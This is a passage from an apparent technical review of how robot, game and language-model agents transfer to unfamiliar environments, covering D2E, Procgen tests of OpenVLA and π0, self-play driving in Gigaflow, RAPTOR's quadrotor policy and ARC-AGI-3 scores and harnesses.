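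They tested this on a real robot with π0.5, a newer model in the same family, and ten demonstrations of each task. The model had trained on seven hours of recordings from their robot, but not on the eight tasks they describe as out-of-domain. On those tasks, a fine-tuned π0.5 succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time without retrieval, 15.0 per cent with image retrieval and 25.0 per cent with retrieval by progress. The paper's abstract instead gives 6.2 per cent without retrieval and 23.8 per cent with retrieval by progress.

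Macesanu and colleagues recorded their own tasks because existing benchmarks make it hard to tell which tasks are new to a model. DROID is part of the pre-training data for models like π0.5, and neither DROID nor LIBERO systematically separates seen from unseen tasks. *ICI-VLA* (2026), another retrieval method, acknowledges that the same objects, layouts and instructions may appear in both the training and test data of the benchmarks it uses.

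*RA-VLA* (2026) adds a training loss that penalizes the model unless it predicts better with relevant demonstrations than with irrelevant ones, which should stop it from ignoring what it retrieves. Like Vintix II, *VLRLA* (2026) includes the robot's own earlier attempts and their rewards in the model's input. This raised success rates in simulation and on a real robot, including on some unseen tasks.

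### From desktop games to robot arms

In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested whether game skills carry over to robots by training a model on recordings of computer games and then fine-tuning it on robots. Game data is attractive mainly because collecting it takes fewer people and less time. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in a month, whereas DROID, a robot dataset that Choi and colleagues describe as comparable in scale, took 50 people at 13 institutions a year.

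The model is InternVL3-1B, a billion-parameter network for images and text. Choi and colleagues trained one version on 259 hours of the human recordings, from 20 games including Minecraft, Stardew Valley and Euro Truck Simulator 2. They trained a second version on those recordings and 1,055 hours of YouTube videos of the same games.

The videos had no record of the player's inputs, so a separate network had to infer them. NitroGen reads such inputs from a gamepad drawn on the screen. The network in *D2E* infers them from their effects, using the picture up to 100 milliseconds after each input. If the view swings to the left, for example, the player probably moved the mouse to the left. Access to these later frames raised the correlation between estimated and true sideways mouse movements from 0.11 to 0.80. Accuracy on key presses rose from 39 to 73 per cent, which means that many of the video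 labels were still wrong.

To control the LIBERO arm, Choi and colleagues gave the model a new output layer, which predicts eight robot movements at a time, instead of using the keyboard and mouse outputs. The rest of the network carries over from the games. They fine-tuned a separate policy for each of the suite's four task sets. All the robot tests in *D2E* came after training on the suite or robot being tested, so none of them is zero-shot.

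The baseline in the next table is the same model with the same robot training and no game data. The figures are success rates.

| Test | No game data | Human recordings | Human recordings and labelled videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, all four sets | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| LIBERO, Long set only | 54.2% | 93.6% | 87.2% |
| Meta-World | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| Real arm, moving a cube to a box | 70.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
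| CANVAS, simulated robot navigation | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |

Most of the LIBERO gain comes from the Long set. On the other three sets, the baseline scored between 93.6 and 97.0 per cent, and game data added at most five points. Such high scores are possible partly because LIBERO's tests closely resemble its demonstrations. Grachev and colleagues' copying agent, which has no trained policy, beat the baseline's overall score.

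Part of the gain on the Long set may come from faster learning. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned for a tenth of the usual number of steps. On some task sets, the baseline made almost no progress for roughly the first 1,000 steps, while the model with game data improved from the start. The baseline might have caught up in a longer run. Each LIBERO result also comes from a single training run, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the gap.

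The evidence from the real arm is weaker because the rise from 70 to 80 per cent amounts to only three more successes. Each model had 30 attempts after training on 208 demonstrations. In Meta-World, game data helped with the harder tasks but slightly lowered the score on the easy ones.

Adding the labelled videos reduced success in LIBERO but raised it in navigation, especially when the instructions were misleading. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects depends on precise examples, which the videos lack, while navigation depends more on high-level planning. This is plausible given the errors in the labels, but the researchers did not test it, for instance by adding similar errors to the human recordings.

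It is also unclear how much of the benefit is specific to games, because the baseline had no extra training in place of the game data. A useful comparison would have been a model trained for the same time on recordings of office software, or on predicting the next frame of ordinary videos.

### From robot arms to games

The reverse transfer, from robots to games, has been much less successful. In *Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models in Procedurally Generated, Open-Ended Action Environments*, Guruprasad, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST screens from all 16 Procgen games and a one-line description of the task. They also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two general language models that can interpret images. None of the five models was trained on Procgen for this test.

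The researchers tested the models on recordings of expert agents, not in live play. Each model chose an action for each recorded screen, and the researchers checked whether it matched the expert's. This is quick and repeatable, but it treats every other action as wrong, even one that would have worked equally well. It also can't measure how a model would recover from its own mistakes.

The robot models output movements, which had to be converted into button choices. OpenVLA normally produces one number between −1 and 1 for each part of a movement. Guruprasad and colleagues limited it to a single number, rescaled that to the range of action numbers in the game's recordings, and rounded the result. Heist, for example, has nine actions, numbered 0 to 8. If the rescaling covers all of them evenly, an output x becomes the whole number nearest to 4 + 4x.

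| Model's output | After rescaling | Action in Heist |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.8, rounded to 1 | Left |
| −0.3 | 2.8, rounded to 3 | Down |
| 0 | 4 | Do nothing |
| 0.3 | 5.2, rounded to 5 | Up |
| 0.8 | 7.2, rounded to 7 | Right |

For a robot, outputs of 0.2 and 0.3 mean nearly the same movement. In Heist, both mean "up", but 0.1 means "do nothing" and 0.4 means "right and down". The buttons are in arbitrary order, so nothing the model has learned about larger and smaller movements applies to them.

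π0 needed more adjustments. It produces 32 numbers, of which the researchers kept the first. It also expects three camera views and a list of joint positions, so they supplied the game screen, two blank images and a list of zeros. Procgen's 64×64-pixel screens also had to fill the 224×224-pixel images that the robot models expect.

Some of the failures came directly from this conversion:

- **Invalid actions.** π0-FAST often produced numbers outside the game's range, and in some games more than 80 per cent of its outputs were invalid. OpenVLA had no invalid outputs because its software forces every number into the permitted range.
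- **A preference for the middle.** OpenVLA's most common choice was "do nothing". Its outputs tend to be near 0, which becomes action 4 in most of the games. π0 also favoured actions from the middle of the list.
- **Missing inputs.** Blank cameras and zeros for the joints were unlike anything in π0's training, which probably made its predictions worse.

Guruprasad and colleagues ranked OpenVLA first. It chose the same action as the expert on 27 per cent of screens in CoinRun, the best result for any model in any game. Their preferred measure was macro recall, which is how often the model is right for each of the expert's actions, averaged over the actions so that common ones don't dominate. OpenVLA typically scored between 9 and 12 per cent on this measure.

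These scores are close to what a model would get without looking at the screen. With nine possible actions, a model that always picks the same one is right every time for that action and never for the other eight, so its macro recall is 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Random choice has the same expected score, which falls to about 8 per cent with 13 actions. OpenVLA scored about 12.5 per cent in Maze, its best game, and 8 per cent in Ninja, its worst. Guruprasad and colleagues attribute the low score in Ninja to special actions that need careful timing, but Ninja's extra actions also lower the score expected by chance.

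OpenVLA's lead over the other models is weak evidence that robot training helps with games, because much of that lead may come from the rule that prevents invalid outputs. Excluding invalid outputs from the calculation raised the accuracy of GPT-4o and π0-FAST considerably, though OpenVLA stayed ahead.

Conversion to button numbers can't explain all the failures, because the general language models didn't depend on it. Their prompt described every action, for example as "right" or "left and up", and they had to give a probability for each. GPT-4o often answered in the wrong format. GPT-4.1 had a stricter prompt, but its macro recall was still only about 7 to 11 per cent, and it chose "right" far too often. Moving right is often correct in Procgen, so GPT-4.1 may have been making a reasonable guess about the games in general rather than responding to the screen.

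Training a small output layer on Procgen recordings, with the rest of each robot model fixed, would help to separate the two problems. If the scores rose well above chance, that would mean the models could already extract useful information from the screen and had lacked only a way to turn it into button presses.

The later benchmark by Guruprasad, Chowdhury and colleagues used Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, again with no training on the game. Each player has six possible actions, and the model had to choose one of the 36 combinations. π0 mostly chose combinations 25 and 26, regardless of the state of the game. In both, one player stands still while the other moves, south in one and east in the other.

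Magma, a model trained on both robots and software interfaces, has an action output designed for seven numbers, so it couldn't represent the choices in Overcooked or the 12 joints of a four-legged robot. The researchers prompted it to write its actions as text instead. In Overcooked, it sometimes wrote screen coordinates, a format it had learned for marking points in images.

GPT-5, a general language model, had the lowest error on recorded robot actions, even though the other two models had trained on robot data. But its prompt included the minimum, maximum and average of many of the numbers it had to predict, so it could keep its error low by staying near the average. In Overcooked, where it had no such shortcut, it did poorly too. All the models in these two benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

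## New driving simulators and new quadrotors: training on randomised vehicles

Robot models and game agents do badly in each other's environments partly because their training data contains nothing in between. Researchers can also prepare an agent for a new simulator by training it on thousands of variations of one kind of problem, such as driving a car or flying a quadrotor, instead of on unrelated suites. The resulting policy is much narrower than a generalist agent, but one driving policy and one quadrotor policy trained this way both worked in outside simulators without further training.

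### Making the target one more sample

Domain randomisation means changing the simulator at random during training, over a range wide enough to include the target environment. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train a network to locate objects in simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The network then located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They argued that, with enough variety in training, the real world may be "just another variation" to the network.

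The same idea works for physics, bodies and goals. In a contextual MDP, this means widening the distribution p(c) from which the simulator draws each episode's context. Engineers still need some knowledge of the target. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), they usually begin by calibrating the simulator against the real system, so that the random variations cover the remaining differences. The policy often has a memory as well.

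Vintix II trains on ten unrelated suites, none of which includes a quadrotor. Training on randomised quadrotors instead covers a continuous range of vehicles, so the training data includes quadrotors slightly lighter and slightly heavier than a new one of 300 grams. However, someone has to know in advance what can change and build a simulator that covers it.

### Learning to drive among copies of itself

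In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy in Gigaflow, a simulator they built for speed. They used self-play, in which an agent practises against copies of itself. A single network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, and learns by PPO from their combined experience. Training uses no recordings of human driving.

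Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It costs less than $8,000, based on the team's estimate of under $5 per million kilometres. Most driving is uneventful, so the software discards the steps where the result was close to the agent's prediction, which make up about 80 per cent of the total. This more than doubled the speed of training.

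The roads come from only eight maps with 136 kilometres of lanes, which the team stretched, sheared and flipped to make 128 versions. Almost everything else varies too:

| What varies | How |
|---|---|
| Size of the road user | 0.8 to 7 metres long, up to 3 metres wide |
| Response to throttle and steering | 0.8 to 1.25 times normal |
| Top speed and maximum acceleration | 0.67 to 1.5 times normal |
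| Driving style | Random reward weights for collisions, comfort, lane position, red lights and reversing |
| Traffic lights | Random timing, and no lights at all in 20% of episodes |
| Bad drivers | Up to 5% sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake for no reason |

Each agent receives its own size, responsiveness and reward weights as inputs, so it doesn't have to work them out. It can observe the size of nearby road users, but not their responsiveness or reward weights. An agent with a small penalty for collisions can learn to push into traffic, and the other agents have to learn to cope with it.

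### Translating three benchmarks into one format

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three outside benchmarks. CARLA has routes of one to three kilometres with staged hazards, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road. nuPlan and Waymax recreate short scenes from recorded real traffic, with simple driving rules controlling the other cars.

The policy's inputs include the vehicle's speed and position in the lane, up to 80 points along nearby lanes and 80 along the road edges, the closest road users, the traffic lights, and a series of points to reach. The policy chooses one of 12 actions, which combine four changes in forward acceleration with three in sideways acceleration. None of the benchmarks uses this format, so the team translated each one by hand.

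CARLA's standard test does not provide the exact positions of other road users or a perfect map, so the team changed the software to supply both. The strongest earlier driving system in the comparison used the same privileged information. In Waymax, the policy also needed a destination, so the team gave it the human driver's final position and two more points 50 and 100 metres further on.

The software also adapts the policy's outputs to each benchmark. For CARLA and Waymax, it runs one step of Gigaflow's own car model for each step of the benchmark. nuPlan takes a planned path instead of a single action, so at every step the software copies the scene into Gigaflow, lets the policy drive all the vehicles for 0.3 seconds, and submits the test car's path.

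This translation removes much of what makes a new suite hard, because the policy doesn't have to find a cyclist in a camera image or work out which number is a speed. The new suite still tests whether the policy can handle new roads, new traffic and a new definition of good driving.

### Scores, collisions and human-like driving

The policy beat the best earlier result on every benchmark, although each earlier policy was trained or hand-designed specifically for its benchmark.

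| Test | Self-play policy | Best earlier policy |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, public test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | At most 94.3 |

The CARLA results are the weakest evidence of transfer, because the eight training maps were altered CARLA maps. The self-play policy's lead on the LAV routes is also uncertain, since the earlier driver's score varied by about 9 points between runs. On the other two sets of routes, the self-play policy left the road more often than the earlier driver.

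The streets in nuPlan and Waymax come from real cities and were new to the policy. Some nuPlan scenes have traffic on the left. Flipping the training maps may have helped there, because it turns right-hand roads into left-hand ones. Waymax has no overall score, so the team created one from distance driven, collisions and departures from the road. The self-play policy still did clearly better on the underlying measures, colliding in 0.43 per cent of scenes, against 4.59 per cent for a policy trained by behaviour cloning.

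Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also went through the failures and sorted them by cause:

- **nuPlan:** 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from pedestrians who followed their recorded path into the car, and two from other vehicles running red lights.
- **Waymax:** 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. In 78 of them the car was already touching something when the scene began, and in 104 the benchmark's own traffic was to blame. The team counted five as avoidable.
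- **CARLA:** A third of all infractions were traffic jams caused by CARLA's own cars, and another fifth involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road.

The team that built the policy also decided who was at fault, though it published videos of the incidents.

In the paper, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving, or three million kilometres, between incidents. This was measured in Gigaflow itself, with the bad drivers and random disturbances removed and every car set to drive cautiously. The result is evidence that the policy drives well among copies of itself on familiar maps, but it can't be compared with human crash rates on real roads.

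Self-play may also produce driving that is safe among copies of the same policy but that people find strange. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this as one of the main obstacles to using such policies on real roads, because a policy that only maximises reward may not coordinate safely with humans. The Waymax results give this worry some support. The self-play car was on average 5.9 metres from the human driver's position, compared with 2.3 metres for the behaviour-cloning policy. On a separate measure of realism, it scored 0.62, while the best of the listed models trained on human driving scored 0.66.

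A 2026 successor, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, adds a little human driving data to self-play and varies the number of training maps. The table gives scores out of 1 in traffic that follows simple driving rules.

| Training maps | Self-play only | With 30 minutes of human driving | With 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
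| 1,000 | 0.84 | | |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | | |
| 50,000 | 0.89 | | |

As in Procgen, added variety helps a great deal at first and less later. Half an hour of human driving helped when maps were scarce, but three hours helped less, and going from 100 maps to 1,000 helped more than either. The number of maps is a rough measure of variety because a single Gigaflow map can have 40 kilometres of lanes.

Transferring to new simulators and quadrotors is a bigger change than Vintix II faced in MetaDrive, where it drove on new maps in a simulator it had trained in. But the task was always to reach a point without crashing, and people translated between the agent and the new environments.

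### A thousand quadrotors and one small network

The driving policy receives a description of its vehicle. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) trained a quadrotor policy that has to infer its vehicle's characteristics in flight. The policy outputs the four rotor commands directly and can fly quadrotors it has never controlled.

An important difference between quadrotors is the thrust-to-weight ratio, which is the maximum thrust divided by the weight. Eschmann and colleagues sampled ratios between 1.5 and 5. Their formula for thrust, as a share of the maximum, is

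thrust = 0.032 + 0.131u + 0.837u²

where u is the motor command, from 0 to 1. A craft hovers when this share equals 1 divided by its ratio, so the weakest craft needs a command of about 0.80 and the strongest about 0.38.

| Command to all four motors | Weakest craft (ratio 1.5) | Strongest craft (ratio 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | Falls at 0.7 g | Hovers |
| 0.59 | Falls at 0.4 g | Climbs at 1.0 g |
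| 0.80 | Hovers | Climbs at 2.3 g |

No single command suits both. A policy without memory can push harder as the craft sinks, but it tends to settle above or below the target height. Eschmann and colleagues add that randomisation makes such a policy over-cautious, because in a dangerous state it has to choose the action that would save the weakest craft. A policy with memory can work out which craft it is flying. If a command of 0.59 makes the craft climb, the ratio must be high. Memory gave the same advantage in the maze of Ghosh and colleagues, where the agent remembered its wrong turn.

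The team sampled 1,000 quadrotors, with masses from 20 grams to 5 kilograms. They sampled the cube root of mass evenly, because it grows in proportion to a craft's size and sampling mass itself evenly would have produced mostly large craft. About 13 per cent of the craft weigh less than 100 grams, compared with under 2 per cent if mass had been sampled evenly. The team set the other properties, such as arm length and resistance to turning, using physical relations between them, with some random variation.

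Next, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate teacher for each quadrotor. Each teacher observes things a real craft usually can't measure, such as the true motor speeds and the force of the wind. All 1,000 teachers learned to fly well. Training took 31 minutes per teacher on one processor core, and about 34 hours for the whole set on a laptop. The team had first tried using reinforcement learning to train a single network with memory to fly every craft, but the training showed no sign of converging.

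Finally, a single student learned from all the teachers. Its input is 22 numbers: position, orientation, velocity, rate of rotation and its own last four commands. A recurrent layer carries 16 values from one step to the next, which serve as its memory. The whole network has 2,084 parameters. Training repeats three steps:

1. The student flies each of the 1,000 craft ten times, for up to five seconds.
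2. For every state it reaches, that craft's teacher supplies the command it would have given.
3. The software adjusts the student's weights to reduce the squared difference between the two commands.

Training the student takes 1,000 rounds and less than two hours. The teachers fly in the first ten rounds, and the student flies after that. It therefore gets corrections in the states that its own mistakes lead to, which ordinary behaviour cloning doesn't provide.

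The student doesn't know which teacher will correct it, so it minimises squared error by outputting the average of the teachers' commands over all the quadrotors that fit its observations so far. This average is a compromise at first, but it approaches the right command for the quadrotor being flown as new observations rule out others.

Vintix II also learned from better-informed experts, but its inputs included the experts' actions, which it could use as hints. The student's memory contains the student's own actions instead, so the student has to learn from their effects.

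### What the flights showed

To test whether the student identifies its quadrotor, Eschmann and colleagues used a linear formula to estimate the quadrotor's thrust-to-weight ratio from the student's 16 memory values. On new flights, the formula explained 95 per cent of the variation, with a typical error of about 0.2 on a scale from 1.5 to 5. The estimate also improved during a flight. The memory therefore contains this information, but this test alone does not show that the student uses it.

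The flights are stronger evidence. The team flew ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, with different motors, propellers and control software. The quadrotors flew a figure of eight at 5.5 seconds per lap and strayed from the path by 0.20 metres on average. On the Crazyflie, a 35-gram research drone, the adaptable policy was only slightly less accurate than one trained for that craft alone, with an error of 0.19 metres compared with 0.17.

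Some tests went beyond the training range. Every training craft had four identical propellers, but the student could still fly a craft after the team replaced up to three of its propellers with a different kind. The student also recovered after a blow from below tipped a craft by more than 90 degrees, and after the team switched the student on while a craft was moving through the air at 4.5 metres a second.

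The student also flew in Flightmare, a quadrotor simulator not used in its training. Flightmare's standard quadrotor has a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12, far above the training limit of 5. The student kept it stable and followed fast paths, but with a large error in height. When the researchers limited the ratio to 5, tracking became excellent, so the out-of-range ratio was evidently a bigger problem than the new simulator.

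Delays caused more trouble than inaccurate physics. Some of the real craft bobbed up and down, and the team reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. The student judges how the craft responds from changes in velocity, but the team had not thought to include such delays in the domain randomisation used to train it. Adding accelerometer data to the velocity readings reduced the bobbing considerably.

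RAPTOR also adapts only to the quadrotor it is flying. The goal is always to hold a position or follow a path, the 22 inputs always mean the same thing, and an engineer reorders the motor commands when a quadrotor numbers its motors differently.

Training on varied bodies has also worked for legged robots. Sridhar and colleagues had suggested more varied bodies as a remedy for REGENT's failure on unseen MuJoCo bodies. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* tests a similar idea with about 1,000 generated robots, including humanoids and robots with four or six legs. As in RAPTOR, a single policy learns from experts that were each trained on one body. Training on more bodies improved control of unseen ones much more than adding data from the same bodies did.

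### CrossFormer's drone test

Doshi, Walke and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Cross-Embodied Learning*, used existing robots instead of sampled ones. Their model, CrossFormer, is a 130-million-parameter transformer trained on recordings from 20 kinds of robot, including single arms, pairs of arms, wheeled robots and a four-legged one. The paper's subtitle also lists "Aviation", but the training data contained no quadcopters.

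CrossFormer has four output layers, which share the rest of the network:

| Output layer | Numbers per action |
|---|---|
| Single arm | 7, for the movement of the hand and gripper |
| Two arms | 14 joint positions |
| Four-legged robot | 12 joint positions |
| Navigation | 2, for the next point to move to |

The researchers used CrossFormer's navigation layer to fly a Tello, a small commercial drone. The model received the view from the drone's camera and chose points on a flat plane, as it would for a wheeled robot. The drone stayed at a fixed height, and the model never controlled the rotors. The researchers tested it once at each of three locations.

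Doshi and colleagues are clear that the model was controlling a new body through an interface it already used. The model did not have to handle the hard part of flying. Three attempts are too few to estimate a success rate.

Across all the robots, CrossFormer succeeded 73 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the same design trained only on data from the robot being tested. Sharing one network among the robots did not lower the average success rate, but a gap of six percentage points is weak evidence that training on recordings of robot arms helps a robot walk or drive.

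### Why rotors are hard for a model trained on games and arms

Meta-World actions and rotor commands both consist of four numbers, so an agent such as JAT could produce output of the right length for a quadrotor, but the numbers work very differently. In Meta-World, three move the hand and the fourth controls the gripper, and if all four are zero the arm stays roughly where it is. Doing nothing for a moment is also harmless in most Atari games. A quadrotor, however, falls when its motors are off, and the command it needs to hover depends on the craft.

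Mistakes also grow quickly. In RAPTOR's formulas, the most agile craft can reach an angular acceleration of 300 radians per second squared, with full thrust on one side and none on the other. If a model mistakenly commands a tenth of this acceleration and the motors respond at once, the craft tilts by ½ × 30 × t² radians in t seconds. The last column of the table gives the tilt that builds up before the next command, at the control rates of several agents.

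| Agent | Commands per second | Time between commands | Tilt from one wrong command |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossFormer, choosing points | 4 | 250 ms | 54° |
| Typical Atari agent | 15 | 67 ms | 4° |
| Gato with a robot arm | 20 | 50 ms | 2° |
| RAPTOR | 100 | 10 ms | 0.1° |

The quadrotor also keeps turning after the command ends, so the next command has to stop the rotation as well as correct the tilt. The least agile quadrotor in RAPTOR's range turns 30 times more slowly and would tolerate control errors far better.

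Computing time is a separate limit, because a real quadrotor keeps moving while the model computes. Most simulators pause until they receive the agent's action, so a slow model can fly a simulated quadrotor as long as its commands are right. The tests of NitroGen and Game-TARS likewise paused the game.

REGENT needs roughly 10 to 16 milliseconds per step, at or just over RAPTOR's 10. By the same formula, a wrong command lasting 16 milliseconds adds only about 0.2 degrees of tilt, so REGENT's speed alone would not rule it out. But each command would arrive 10 to 16 milliseconds after the observation, and RAPTOR began to bob with velocity delays in that range. REGENT would probably need similar delays in its training or demonstrations, and it would need a computer that the craft can carry. RAPTOR's student uses less than a tenth of the processing power on even the smallest test craft. Gato,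 with 1.2 billion parameters, is more than 500,000 times larger than that student.

REGENT's input also doesn't include its own recent commands and their effects, which RAPTOR's student uses to adapt. Demonstrations from the same craft would include suitable hover commands. If the craft then picked up a load, the retrieved commands would be too weak, and REGENT would have little information about why the craft was sinking.

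One way around these limits is for a slow general model to choose where to go a few times a second while a small controller, such as RAPTOR's, runs the rotors. CrossFormer's drone test used a similar arrangement. But in a quadrotor suite whose actions are rotor speeds, the added controller, not the general model, would handle the new part of the task.

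## Unfamiliar games without instructions: language models on ARC-AGI-3

RAPTOR flew many different quadrotors, but its goal and the meaning of its inputs never changed. In ARC-AGI-3, a suite of small puzzle games with one fixed format, the agent has to discover each game's rules and goal by playing. The best language models' scores on the suite rose from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent in about eight months of 2026.

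### Games that explain nothing

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the agent receives a 64×64 grid of cells in 16 colours. The agent can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell, but each game allows only some of these. Nothing moves until the agent acts, though an action may set off a short animation.

The agent gets no instructions or list of objects. The designers also left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go", so the games contain no written hints like the ones SIMA 2 read in The Gunk. The games rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things can fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals.

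Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine the rules the player has met so far. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore doesn't mean everyone can solve every game. In one public game, vc33, six of the ten players finished all seven levels and one finished none, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

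The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models over the internet, and the other 55 for a competition in which agents run offline. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and have mostly different mechanics.

### How a level becomes a score

The score compares the agent with people who were also playing for the first time. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for a completed level:

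level score = (human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The human figure for a level is the upper median of the number of actions taken by the players who completed it. With four or five such players, this is the third-lowest number. If the human figure is 20 and the agent takes 25 actions, the agent scores (20/25)² = 0.64. With 40 actions it scores 0.25. An unfinished level scores 0, and in the official tests the foundation stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions as the human figure.

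The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21.

| What the agent does in a six-level game | Game score |
|---|---|
| Finishes every level with as many actions as the human | 100% |
| Finishes the first three levels with as many actions as the human | 28.6% |
| Finishes every level with twice as many actions | 25% |
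| Finishes only the first level, with three times as many actions | 0.5% |

An agent that completes the whole game at half the human's efficiency scores only 25 per cent, so it can do well and still get a low score. But a score near 0.5 per cent means that an agent rarely gets past the tutorial.

### From 0.5 to 100 per cent

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any model on the semi-private games, at 0.50 per cent, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent. The next versions also scored below 1 per cent, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 at 0.18 per cent in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists later scores of 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July.

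In September, GPT-6 Astra got very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses, the software that passes a model observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. The standard harness carried forward only the notes the model chose to write, while the provider adapter also kept its reasoning from earlier steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it answers.

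| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning made the tests cheaper because the model needed fewer actions to finish a game, so the harness called it fewer times. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels.

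By 17 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the results that the foundation released on 4 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached this score with a provider adapter and scored 70.3 per cent with the standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 per cent with an adapter and 49.8 per cent with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 per cent with the standard harness, the highest of the three.

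The harness explains only the last 20 to 50 points of the rise. The launch tests also let a model carry its written reply to the next turn, and under those conditions OpenAI's best score rose from 0.20 per cent to 62.7 per cent in six months.

The ability was still rare in autumn 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small scored about the same on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9 and 81.7 per cent), which provides all the examples needed to work out a rule. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44 per cent and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55 per cent. Some of that difference may come from the harness, but being able to infer a rule from given examples clearly doesn't guarantee that a model can find the examples itself.

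### What changes when a model keeps its reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it replies. Suppose that on turn 12 it works out that the red square is the player, that grey cells block it, and that a blue bar shrinks with every move, then replies with only "key 3". If the harness keeps the reply but discards the reasoning, the model has to infer all of this again on turn 13 and may reach a different conclusion.

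OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that avoid this, both part of its ordinary API. The first keeps the reasoning from earlier turns in the model's input. The second, compaction, condenses the older part of the conversation when the conversation gets too long. Some such step is necessary because a full grid has 4,096 cells, so at one token per cell, 100 turns would fill more than 400,000 tokens.

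OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that enabling two settings roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score without changing its weights. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of the game cd82, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with the two settings enabled.

This fits Ghosh and colleagues' argument that an agent in an unfamiliar level needs memory even when the whole level is visible. But the weak exploration of Vintix II showed that a record of past attempts is not enough by itself.

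It is debatable whether a score achieved with a special harness should be credited to the model. In his reply to OpenAI, ARC Prize Foundation co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

An earlier test shows why he makes this distinction. The foundation had asked researchers to build general harnesses using only three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. In a version of TR87, one of the unfamiliar games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University, which lets the model search its past moves with Python code. In BP35, another unfamiliar game, it scored 0 with or without the harness. A high score in a few games is therefore weak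 evidence of how well a system will do in the next one.

### Writing the rules as a program

GPT-6 Astra often built what ARC Prize calls a compact symbolic world model of the game. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes *Schema*, a harness from July 2026 that makes language models do this explicitly. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how an action changes those objects, and tests the program against everything that has happened in the game so far.

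Suppose pressing key 1 moves a red square up by four cells. The model writes this as a rule in a program. Two moves later, the square stops next to a grey cell, contrary to the rule, so the model adds that grey cells block movement. Once the program reproduces the whole history, the model can search it for a route to the presumed goal. With five keys there are almost 10 million sequences of ten moves, and a computer can try them in the program without making a move in the game.

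The scoring favours this method because it counts only actions in the game, not computation. The games also suit it because the engine can replay a recorded game exactly, so one wrong prediction is enough to show that a rule needs changing. In a simulator with sensor noise or random disturbances, the model would need repeated trials to tell a wrong rule from random error.

When a world model written as a program turns out to be wrong, the language model can find and change the faulty line after a few moves, without the further training that a trained world model such as Newt's would need.

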